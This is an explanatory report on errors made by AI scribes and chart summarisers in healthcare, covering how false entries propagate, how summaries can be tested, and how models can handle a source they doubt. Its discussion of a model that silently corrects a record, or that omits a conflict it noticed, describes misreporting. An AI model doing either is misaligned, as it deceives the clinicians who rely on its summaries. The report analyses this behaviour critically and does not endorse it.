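Some patients in England have found such errors themselves. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from the public. One patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary and eventually had it corrected. Healthwatch warns that errors that staff miss may stay in the record if the patient doesn't catch them.

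Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes more of the watchdog's cases. One test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had a type of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

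These stories don't measure how common the errors are, because people chose to send them in. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes.

Doctors report similar problems. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that doctors in a large American hospital system left in a scribe's app. After they excluded 77 comments unrelated to safety, the largest group among the other 390 (18.5%) concerned medication errors, such as misspelt drug names and wrong doses. But doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 consultations, and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments. The 18.5% is a share of comments, so the share of notes with medication errors could be much higher or lower.

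In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British family doctors in August 2025, 32% of the 141 who used AI scribes said errors occurred often or always. Even so, 55% rated the output as better than standard notes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured errors more directly in *One note in three*. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes from the same 142 consultations, which were recorded or scripted for research. AI models then searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of the notes, the reviewers failed to refute at least one.

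Some of these errors would mislead any later reader who had only the chart. Two scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed. Another note listed a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it.

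The 31.3% depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. In a sample of the notes, the same reviewing model accepted 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The notes were also unsigned drafts, and the scribes had no access to a patient record that could have supplied names and dates. Signed notes may contain fewer errors, depending on how carefully doctors check them.

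### A false diagnosis of diabetes

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case in London in which a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening after someone filed a false AI summary, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him.

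The man later found the entry that had introduced the diagnosis. It was marked as written by Annie, an AI tool that summarises incoming documents for family doctors. According to the entry, he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina and was taking listed doses of several drugs. The hospital's address was given as Care Road in "Health City". He had gone to hospital at about that time with tonsillitis, which the entry did not mention.

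An NHS representative told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the mistake and begun correcting the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. The screening invitation presumably followed from that entry, and could also have made the diagnosis look better established. A model summarising the man's record a month later might have found a diagnosis, a list of drugs and a screening appointment, all from one false summary.

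There is less evidence that errors spread from AI notes into other clinicians' notes. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes a patient whose clinicians copied wrong details from AI notes into later notes, but the account comes from a single Reddit post.

### Do AI summaries in the chart make later summaries worse?

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested this directly. Its researchers took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records that predates AI-written notes. A model read the notes from each admission and wrote the hospital course, which the researchers compared with the one by the patient's own clinician. They then inserted extra text until it made up between 5% and 50% of the record, and the model wrote the hospital course again. They inserted four kinds of text:

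- AI summaries of the notes up to that point, written by the open model Qwen3.8-27B
- passages copied from earlier notes
- template wording that contained no facts about the patient
- copied passages that Qwen had reworded.

The insertions went in the same places each time, and the copied and template text matched the AI summaries in length, so added length alone could not explain a difference between them. The reworded passages helped separate the effect of AI wording from the effect of what an AI includes.

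The main reader was Gemma 4 26B, and six other open models repeated parts of the test. The table shows the main reader's results on ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much wording two texts share in the same order. A negative number means the first kind of text led to summaries that scored lower against the clinician's.

| Comparison | 10% of record inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
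| AI summaries against copied text | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Reworded copies against copied text | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| AI summaries against reworded copies | −0.28 | −0.59 | −0.92 |

Inserting AI summaries into the record lowered the score, but rewording alone did not, so the harm came from the summaries' content. Copied and template text mostly left later summaries unchanged. All seven readers scored lower with AI summaries than with copied text, by 0.66 to 1.13 points when inserted text made up a quarter of the record. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between repeated runs.

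The lower scores came mostly from claims that the clinician's version neither supported nor contradicted. With half the record inserted, the main reader's summaries contained about five more claims after AI summaries than after copied text. The share of claims that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the share it contradicted rose by only 0.6 points. Many of the extra claims may have been true details that the clinician had left out. Qwen's instructions could explain some of this, because they asked it to add supporting detail rather than repeat the main points. A tool with different instructions might do less harm.

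### How often does a planted diagnosis reappear?

The researchers also studied "diagnostic overcall", in which an AI note records a possible diagnosis that the clinicians were not seriously considering. For example, a doctor might mention a cancer's return, calling it "unlikely", only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model could then record that the team was actively considering it.

To measure how often such statements spread, the researchers did the following:

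1. They chose a diagnosis that the record did not seem to contain. A "related" diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and an "unrelated" one rarely does.
2. Qwen reworded a passage from one note without changing its content. This version served as the control.
3. Qwen added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an unconfirmed possibility.
4. The reader summarised both versions of the record, and a model judge checked each summary for the diagnosis.

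The propagation rate is the share of admissions in which planting the diagnosis made it appear:

propagation rate = (1/N) Σ m_i(planted) × [1 − m_i(control)]

N is the number of admissions. For admission i, m_i is 1 if the summary mentions the diagnosis as possible or confirmed, and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 100 summaries mention the diagnosis after it is planted, but the control summary also mentions it in five of those cases, the propagation rate is 25%.

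The main reader repeated related planted diagnoses 24.6% of the time and unrelated ones 16.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for five other readers ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records repeated planted diagnoses most often, and the one with the lowest rating did so least often. A hospital that chose a summariser by its accuracy rating might therefore get one that passes on more of these errors.

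The amount of text about the diagnosis may also matter. Qwen typically added 16 words, but when another model added only five or six, the main reader's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%.

Nearly all the diagnoses that reached a summary were still worded as possibilities. At most 0.6% of pairs had a summary that presented a diagnosis as confirmed.

Standard quality scores did not detect the planted diagnoses, since one hedged phrase has little effect on the score for a whole document. Across all models and measures, only two of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and chance alone would produce three or four.

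A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the model judge in 22 of them about whether the planted diagnosis had reached the summary. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be real errors. Most of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record. The researchers had searched each chart for the diagnosis's official title and a list of synonyms, so they could have missed a condition recorded under another name. The 24.6% is therefore the rate at which an added possible diagnosis reached the summary, and only some of those diagnoses were false.

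Seven of the 14 genuine errors reached the summary. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs with and without propagation, so this does not imply a propagation rate of 50%. The clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The planted text was also artificial, since about 95% of Qwen's additions used the official title of the diagnosis word for word, which clinicians seldom do. The study did not include the leading commercial models. Each inserted AI summary drew only on the original notes, so the study covered only one round of the loop.

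### What could happen over several rounds?

A simple calculation shows why it matters which documents each model reads. Suppose an error in a document has a 25% chance (close to the main reader's rate for related diagnoses) of passing into a summary of it, and that each round of summarizing is independent.

If each model sees only the previous summary, the error has to get through every time. The chance that it survives three rounds is:

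0.25³ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

If the original note stays in the chart and every model reads it, the error gets a new chance each time. The chance that it appears in at least one of three summaries is:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58, or 58%

The first arrangement is like a hospital sending a family doctor only the discharge summary, which someone later condenses again. This arrangement would be a poor way to clean up a record, because a true statement with the same 25% chance would disappear just as quickly.

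A hospital chart is closer to the second arrangement, except that the summaries may stay in the chart too. If each mention of the error had an independent 25% chance of reaching the next summary, the chance of the error appearing in a given summary would rise from 25% for the first to 35% for the third. The chance of it appearing in at least one of the three would still be 58%, because the chart gains extra mentions only after a summary has included the error. Real models may respond differently, since repetition affects some much more than others.

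The rounds are unlikely to be independent, because a model that leaves an error out of one summary will probably leave it out again if it reads the same note. If the outcome were the same in every round, the figure would be 25% in both arrangements. The true figure is therefore probably between 1.6% and 25% in the first arrangement and between 25% and 58% in the second.

The answer also depends on the model and the error. At the lowest rate for related diagnoses, 5.8%, the 58% would fall to 16%, and at the highest, 31.2%, it would rise to 67%. These rates are for tentative diagnoses in a single passage. A current drug is more important to include in a summary, so "on heparin" would probably be carried over more often.

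### Can a possibility turn into a fact?

The planted diagnoses nearly always remained possibilities, but this was after only one round. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then repeatedly paraphrase the results. A model judge compared how certain each version sounded. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the sentences sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one case, Qwen3 8B changed a sentence saying that lung disease might explain a finding to say that lung disease was the cause.

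Different instructions may explain why the hospital summaries kept hedges more often. Belem and colleagues used simple prompts, whereas the prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* told the readers to hedge a finding wherever the notes did. Such prompts also helped in the paraphrasing experiments, but did not eliminate the problem. The judge also counted slight increases in certainty, which are less serious than turning a possibility into a diagnosis. Human raters often disagreed about which version sounded more certain.

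Repeated translation causes similar drift. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortions accumulated as models translated text back and forth, and that the amount of distortion depended on the languages.

### How is this different from training on AI text?

In all these experiments, the models stayed the same and only the text they read changed, which can be enough to change their answers considerably. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave a model a set of web pages and asked it the same question ten times. They turned one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with that article, and repeated the process. In other versions, they replaced every page at once or added the articles to a searchable collection. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

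One question was who the best streamers are on Twitch, a video site. At first the answers varied, but after five rounds they all named the same people. When Druck and Smith ran this simulation nine times, the answers settled on different names each time, so the final names depended partly on which answers happened to become articles.

Patient charts may be less vulnerable to this. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, which have one correct answer, and the models in their study disproportionately cited articles they had written themselves. The hospital experiment showed no sign of such a preference. When AI summaries made up half of the record, Qwen's score fell by 1.04 points even though it had written those summaries, compared with 0.97 for the main reader.

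Model collapse is a different process, in which developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new reports alone and repeated the cycle. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. This was a worst case, because the later generations were trained on no human-written reports. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more variety.

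Once filed, a false note can affect the next summary of a patient's chart, but the hospital can stop this by removing the note and anything derived from it. Training a new model on AI-written notes takes longer to have an effect, but it can affect every patient whose records the model handles, and deleting the notes afterwards does not change the model. The false diabetes entry could have caused an error in the next summary of that man's record, but a single entry would probably make little difference to a model trained on millions of notes.

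## What should a model do when it doubts its source?

When a model doubts an important statement, it is usually safest to report the statement together with the evidence against it. Developers' published rules tend to favor this approach but allow others. The wording should also differ between a summary for a court and one for a doctor on the ward.

Suppose the model summarising the heparin patient's chart on day 7 now has the drug orders as well as the notes, so it can see that they conflict. It could respond in five ways.

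| Response | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Repeat the statement | "The patient is on heparin." |
| Correct it silently | "Heparin stopped on day 3." |
| Leave it out | Nothing about heparin |
| Repeat it with a flag | "The day 7 note lists heparin, but the drug orders show a stop on day 3." |
| Decline and ask | "Is the patient still on heparin? The notes and the drug orders disagree." |

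### Repeat it or correct it?

The case for repeating the statement is that the doctor who signed the note is responsible for the patient and may have information unavailable to the model. The order could have ended by mistake, for example because nobody renewed it after an operation. The note would then be the only evidence that the team still wanted the patient to have heparin. Models also wrongly flag many correct notes, so a summariser that never overrides the record is at least predictable.

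But "The patient is on heparin" goes further than the note, which only records a plan to give it. Respect for the doctor's authority is a reason to report the plan, which a summary can do without asserting that anyone carried it out.

A model can reasonably correct its source silently when the evidence is overwhelming. If the orders show that heparin was stopped and the medication record shows no doses since, a doctor handing over to a colleague would say that the heparin had stopped. Nobody expects a handover to list every outdated line in the chart, and the colleague gets a short, correct statement.

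The drawback is that the reader can't see that the model made a judgement. In the case Hersh describes, a summary based on the orders without comment would have hidden the only sign that the woman's doctors thought she was receiving heparin.

### Leave it out, flag it or ask?

Any summary leaves out most of the chart, so leaving out a doubtful detail is often the natural choice when it hardly matters, such as the date of an old clinic visit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, recommends omitting uncertain details that are not essential to the response. That advice does not cover a doubtful entry for a blood thinner, because the drug is essential to the summary.

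Omission is most dangerous when the doubtful statement is a warning. Suppose a chart lists a penicillin allergy without describing any reaction. If the model leaves the allergy out and it is real, a doctor may prescribe penicillin. Repeating a false allergy can also do harm. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Copy and Paste ETTO* (2017) describes a physician who amends the record to show that a patient was never allergic to an antibiotic. If someone later copies the original note, the patient may not get the most suitable drug. If the model reports the entry and the reason for doubt, the doctor can ask the patient about it.

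In the case of the mistaken "PE" entry, the letters had originally stood for "physical examination", according to PSNet's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (2018). Clinicians read them as "pulmonary embolism" and gave the patient an unnecessary CT scan to rule out a second one. If a summary had flagged that nothing else in the chart supported a first embolism, someone might have questioned the entry before ordering the scan.

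However, flags take time to check. Suppose a summary has ten flags, only one of which marks a real error, and the doctor has time to check three. If the doctor picks at random, the chance of finding the error is 30%. If the model shows only its three strongest flags and the real error is among them, the doctor will find it. A simple rule is to show a flag when:

p × benefit of catching the error > cost of checking

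Here p is the probability that the statement is wrong. If a check takes one minute and catching a stale heparin entry is worth 100 minutes, a flag is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. If catching a wrong visit date is worth two minutes, p must be above 50%. These values are invented. Sensible thresholds would be higher, because each false flag makes readers less likely to check the others, and the rule doesn't include that effect.

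A model that flags a note should describe the conflict, not just label the note unreliable, because a general warning can discredit true statements too. One model rejected even true claims when told in the prompt that the reports shared a source.

Asking is best when a mistake could cause serious harm, the record cannot settle the question, and someone who knows the answer is available. In a similar example in the *Model Spec*, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI counts both guessing ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" as violations.

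But a tool that writes summaries overnight may have nobody to ask, and refusing to write the summary would withhold everything else in it. The model can instead write the rest and put its question where the heparin line would have been. This is similar to flagging the line, except that the model doesn't commit to either version.

### What do developers' rules require?

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* says that, by default, models should not mislead people, including through lies of omission, which it defines as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A model that noticed the stop order and wrote only "The patient is on heparin" would break this rule. A model that never compared the notes with the orders probably would not, because it withheld nothing deliberately.

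OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A model that silently corrects the record or simply repeats it gives a confident answer, which ranks first if right and last if wrong. A model that flags its doubt gives a hedged answer, which ranks second at best. The ranking doesn't determine which answer is right, though. If the user wants to know what the day 7 note contains, "continue heparin" is a confident right answer.

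Under another rule in the same document, however, a model asked to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should change nothing that the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat, it may mention that the text seems to need correcting, but when its output goes straight into other software, it should follow the instructions "without comment".

OpenAI illustrates this with a program for finding the smallest number in a list. The program starts from zero, so it gives the wrong answer if every number is positive. If the model is asked only to add labels for data types, it should leave the bug alone in both settings, but in a chat it should point the bug out.

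The *Model Spec* lists translation, annotation and formatting as examples of transformation, followed by "etc.", so it is unclear whether the rule covers summaries. A summary restates someone else's text, as a translation does, but its reader often takes it as a set of facts, and the *Model Spec* separately says that models should make sure their factual claims about the world are correct. The conflict is sharpest when a hospital's software inserts the summary directly into a chart. The rule on transformation would then favour not mentioning the stop order, but the rule against lies of omission, which has the same level of authority, would favour mentioning it.

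Only explicit instructions can override the rule against lying, so a request for "just the summary" arguably doesn't justify hiding a serious conflict, though a developer could reasonably read the rules differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". That may help when a user asks why a patient is still on heparin, which assumes that the patient is, but a request to summarise the chart contains no such assumption.

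Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It also asks Claude to volunteer information that the user would probably want, although other considerations can outweigh this. It rules out using technically true statements to create a false impression. For example, "According to the day 7 note, the patient is on heparin" is technically true, but it would mislead a doctor if Claude had seen the stop order and left it out.

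However, the constitution applies these standards only to sincere assertions. Claude can answer within a framework that is clear from context, such as by explaining a religious teaching without endorsing it. A summary could count as such a framework, with every line understood as "according to the file". This depends on the reader, and a doctor who opens a summary at the start of a shift probably wants to know about the patient, not just what the file says. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which leaves open whether "summarise these notes" includes comparing them with the orders.

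Companies that build summary tools on these models can override many of the defaults with their own instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. A hospital that wants flags should therefore ask for them explicitly.

### How do people correct records?

Guidance for clinicians is mostly about keeping bad copies out of the chart. Hersh would let doctors copy verified history, such as an old operation, but not recent findings likely to change, such as a physical examination. Doctors who copy text should name the source and check that the text is still correct. By this standard, a summary could include an old appendectomy with a citation, but the heparin line would need checking first.

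The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends telling clinicians when their notes are inaccurate or too repetitive. Its *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* also cites experts who agreed that nobody should copy signature lines or move text between different patients' charts. A summariser could help with the feedback by sending each conflict to the note's author as well as showing it to the reader. The author could then correct the note for everyone who opens the chart afterwards.

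Correcting an error in a chart usually means adding to the record. In the "PE" case, PSNet reports that staff updated the record with the sentence "This patient never had a pulmonary embolism". This is more useful than deleting the entry, because a doctor who finds "PE" in an old note can also find out that it is wrong.

American law takes a similar approach. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main health privacy regulation, patients can ask a hospital to amend their records. The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. If it agrees, it must at least identify the affected entries and attach the amendment or a link to it, but it does not have to erase the original. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must attach or link to the disputed entry. When the hospital later discloses that entry, it must include the statement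 or an accurate summary of it.

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected "without undue delay". They can also have incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement. Even after a correction, a hospital may have to keep a mistaken diagnosis in the file, marked as mistaken, to explain why the patient received a particular treatment.

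Of the five responses, flagging is closest to these rules, because it keeps the original statement, adds the correction and shows where each came from. Silent correction looks more like overwriting the entry. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a summary doesn't change the chart, and anyone can still open the original note. The rules for amending records are therefore a stronger argument against letting a model edit a chart than against letting it write "Heparin stopped on day 3" in a summary.

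An attached correction works only if it stays with the statement it corrects. In the allergy example from Patient Safety Solutions, someone copies the old note without the amendment. A RAG system could fail the same way if it retrieves the passage that lists the allergy but not the amendment stored elsewhere. To prevent this, the software should store the statement and its correction together and always retrieve both.

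### What is the summary for?

Readers sometimes need to know about a false statement in the record. If Hersh's patient had sued the hospital, a lawyer would have wanted to know that the notes listed heparin day after day while the medication record showed no doses. A summary that left out the heparin plan without saying so would have omitted important evidence.

*Plagiarized Passages in ED Chart Cause Legal Problems* explains that a patient's lawyer can use wrong copied text against an emergency doctor, arguing either that the text should have alerted the doctor to the problem or that the doctor never took the history or did the examination. The article cites a survey of malpractice insurers in which copying and pasting was the most common allegation in cases involving electronic records, appearing in 71% of them.

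NORCAL Group's *Pasted and Template Text in an EHR Leads to Problematic Medical Records* describes a lawsuit against a family doctor who had never corrected text pasted from other patients' records. The text made the doctor look disorganised and careless, which weakened the defence. A model that tidied such a file before summarising it for the court would make the doctor's record-keeping look better than it was.

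European law also ties accuracy to purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that the right to rectification does not let the candidate correct wrong answers afterwards. The answers are meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, so the wrong ones are an accurate record of that knowledge. Similarly, "continue heparin" accurately records the text of the day 7 note but does not accurately describe the patient's treatment.

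The same applies outside medicine. An auditor checking a refund from 2024 needs the shop's old 30-day policy, while a customer returning something today needs the 60-day one. If a request doesn't make the purpose clear, the model can give the current answer first and then the older one with its dates.

For the heparin patient, the wording could vary with the purpose and with the records the model has read.

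| Purpose | Records available | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or court case | Notes and drug orders | "The notes from days 4 to 7 contain 'continue heparin'. The orders show that a doctor stopped it on day 3." |
| Current treatment | Notes and drug orders | "No active heparin order since day 3. The day 7 note still lists heparin. Please confirm the plan." |
| Current treatment | Notes only | "The day 7 note lists heparin, in the same words as the day 1 note. This summary does not cover drug orders." |

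None of these versions states whether the patient is on heparin. "No active heparin order" is a claim about the orders, so it remains true even if someone stopped the order by mistake. To write "The patient is not receiving heparin", the model would need better evidence, such as a medication record with no recent doses.

The notes-only wording is useful even when the model has no reason to suspect an error. It attributes the line to the note and names the records the model has not read, so a doctor knows where to look.

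If every sentence began with "according to the notes", readers would soon stop noticing the phrase. It may be better to list the records once at the top and attribute individual statements only if they change quickly or could cause serious harm, such as those about current drugs, allergies and planned operations. Including the date and source of each conflicting statement should also help if another model later summarises the summary, because the conflict could then remain clear even if the new version dropped a word like "possibly".

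## How should summaries be tested when the documents cannot be trusted?

Testing summaries of an unreliable record requires a reference more reliable than the record and a set of errors planted in the record. Comparing summaries with the reference shows how many false statements end up in summaries in ordinary use. Planted errors show what makes a system repeat a false statement and how often it warns the reader. Hospital studies have mostly checked summaries against the chart itself, which provides neither kind of evidence.

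### Score each claim twice

The tester scores each claim twice, first for faithfulness to the record and then against the best evidence outside the text that the model summarised. For a current drug, that evidence could be the drug orders or the log of doses given. For an old operation it may come from the patient, and for a disputed diagnosis from a panel of specialists who settle their disagreements.

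Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims, and the notes support 980 of them. The tester can check 400 of the 980 against drug orders and test results, and finds that 20 are false. The tool's faithfulness is 98%, and the estimate of e, the share of supported claims that are false, is 20/400, or 5%. That estimate applies only to claims about drugs and tests. The other 580 claims may include family histories and old diagnoses, whose error rate could be very different, so the tester should report them as unchecked.

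McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn against giving a model information from after the time at which it is supposed to be working. A model that summarises a chart on day 7 should be given nothing from day 8 or later. The tester can still use later evidence, such as a scan on day 13, to decide what was true on day 7.

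*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) gave 16 set-ups of open models a short brief about a neighbourhood, then labelled each of their claims twice, by its origin (the brief or the model's training) and by whether it was correct. The models also faced a false statement that the brief refuted. How well they resisted it was partly separate from how well they read the brief, which an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown. But the brief served as the standard of correctness, so the test could detect when a model abandoned a good source but not when it trusted a bad one.

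Software could produce part of the second score for a hospital. EHR-Inspector, the checker that Kwon and colleagues built, already compares notes with drug and test data, but it does not check past history or future plans.

### Change one thing at a time

Double scoring doesn't show why an error got through. A false line about heparin may reach the summary because it occurs six times, because it is the newest entry, or because the model repeats whatever it reads. To separate these causes, a tester can make two versions of a record that differ in one respect and compare the summaries. *DeVisE* (2025) describes this method with 166,731 altered notes, each with one vital sign or personal detail changed. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* uses the same method to measure how often a planted diagnosis reached a summary.

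Four changes would cover the main problems.

| Change | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | "Continue heparin" in one old note | The same line in six notes |
| Superseded document | The hospital's current heparin guideline | The current guideline and the one it replaced |
| Planted error | No mention of an aspirin allergy | A note that lists an aspirin allergy the patient doesn't have |
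| Later correction | The note with the false allergy | The same note, then one stating that the patient has no allergy |

A tester can also combine changes to see whether one later correction can outweigh many copies of an error, which seems to be untested. Four versions of each chart would be enough, with the error appearing once or six times and the correction present or absent. If copying matters, the correction should fail more often when the error appears six times than when it appears once. The extra copies also lengthen the chart, so the versions with one copy need harmless text added to match.

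Planting an error cleanly is hard because charts repeat information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by researchers at an evaluation company, describes 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error. In the correct notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a later check. Repetition also makes it hard to plant false statements. If a tester changes "heparin stopped" in one note but misses it in another, the chart contradicts itself, and the test becomes easier than intended.

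Someone also has to confirm that the planted statement is false. Some of the planted diagnoses in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* turned out to be reasonable. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar problem when testing whether models can spot bugs in code that describes computer chips. In six of 120 pairs, the supposedly faulty version worked correctly, and those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to have missed.

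Putting too many errors in one record would make it unrealistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test on scientific papers, spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper and kept a clean fourth copy to count false alarms. It also graded the errors from subtle to blatant. The same grading would be useful for medical charts, since a tool might catch an absurd dose but miss one that is wrong but plausible.

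### Count repeats, flags and omissions

Suppose a hospital has 100 charts in which the heparin has stopped and the notes are correct. It makes a second version of each and plants a current "continue heparin" in the notes. The tool summarises all 200 records, with these results for the altered ones:

| What the summary does | Number | Faithfulness score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the error silently | 60 | Correct | False |
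| Repeats it with a flag | 15 | Correct | False, but the reader has a warning |
| Omits it | 25 | No claim to score | No claim to score |

The tool also flags 10 of the 100 clean records. For simplicity, suppose that no summary has more than one flag and that every flag in the altered set concerns the planted line.

A faithfulness test would pass the 60 summaries that repeat the planted line without comment. The tool would score 100% on that line, because all 75 summaries that mention it match their source.

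The recall of the flags, the share of planted errors that they mark, is 15%. Their precision, the share of flags that mark a real error, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. But half the records in the test contain an error, and far fewer real ones may. If r is recall, f is the share of clean records flagged and p is the share of records with such an error:

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

With r = 0.15, f = 0.10 and p = 0.05, precision is 7.3%. Out of 1,000 real records, 50 would contain the error, and the tool would flag seven or eight of them, along with 95 of the 950 clean ones. A doctor would have to check about 14 flags to find one error. That might be worthwhile if the error concerned a blood thinner, but not if it concerned the date of an old clinic visit.

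When 5% of records contain errors, precision depends heavily on how many clean records the tool flags. If the tool caught every error but still flagged 10% of clean records, precision would rise only to 34%. If it still caught just 15% of errors but flagged 1% of clean records, precision would be 44%. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 95% of these records correctly, compared with 86% for the tool in the example. McKinney and colleagues warn about this problem for rare conditions and recommend measures that count both missed cases and false alarms.

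This tool may not be able to detect the error. In 100 pairs, it flagged 15 altered records and 10 clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 25 omissions also need to be compared with summaries of records that don't contain the error. If the tool leaves heparin out of 25 of those too, it probably omits the drug because it ranks it as unimportant, not because it detected the error. A tool that can read the drug orders might also correct the error without saying so, and the table would need a separate row for that outcome.

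A warning should count as detecting a planted error only if it identifies that error. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty modules as faulty but gave the right reason for only 41%. If testers only counted warnings, a summariser that attached a vague warning to most records would appear to detect errors just as well.

A model judge can do much of the counting if it is asked a specific question. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, judges scored a flawed note below its correct twin in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design, when the error was an added or altered statement. When something was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Judges did better on missing facts when they first listed the facts and then checked each one. A tester who planted the error already knows what to look for and can ask the judge a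 specific question, such as whether the summary states that the patient is on heparin. People should still check a sample of the judge's answers.

### Repeat the runs

Language models can write a different summary each time they read the same chart. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) argues for several runs per document, based on an analysis of more than 28,000 summaries. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that take clinical actions, because one run can show whether the agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

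Unless each test is repeated, a tester can mistake this variation for an effect of the planted change. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, show how to subtract it. They asked a RAG system 400 factual questions, first with access to one part of a web collection and then with all seven parts. They kept the model and its instructions the same and asked each question twice under each condition. A model judge, which was not told which condition each answer came from, decided which answers meant the same thing.

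excess change = disagreement between collections − disagreement between repeats

The answers disagreed in 21.125% of comparisons between collections, but also in 10.875% of comparisons between repeated runs on the same collection. The larger collection therefore accounted for 10.25 percentage points of the disagreement. A tester who compared only one answer from each collection would have attributed about twice as much disagreement to the new documents.

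Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. In 800 comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the answer key and 34 began to match it. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which does not affect the accuracy score.

This audit suits any collection that changes, such as a hospital's guidelines or a patient's growing chart. It measures how much answers change, but not whether the changes are harmful. When Ning and Li asked who plays a character in a television series, the system's answer changed from "unknown" to the right actor. A hospital would therefore need the second score to tell improvements from new errors. Ning and Li only added documents, so their results don't show how much answers change when a new policy replaces an old one. They also tested models from only one family.

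Pairing also helps show whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose 60 of 100 summaries repeat an error that appears once in the source record, and 68 repeat it when it appears six times. McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues recommend for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the records whose result changed. If 12 summaries began to repeat the error and four stopped, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. If eight began and none stopped, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The totals are 60 and 68 in both cases, so reporting only the totals would hide this difference.

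Running a model several times cannot remove mistakes it makes consistently. When Mahmud asked each of three commercial models for five verdicts per module, all five agreed for 93% to 94% of modules, and taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy. If a summariser repeats the heparin line in every run, more runs will show that the mistake is consistent but will not correct it.

### What existing tools can contribute

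Doctors can already rate summaries with a standard form, the PDSQI-9, which covers nine qualities, including accuracy, citations, thoroughness and usefulness. Croxford, Gao and colleagues created it with staff from Epic and described it in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025).

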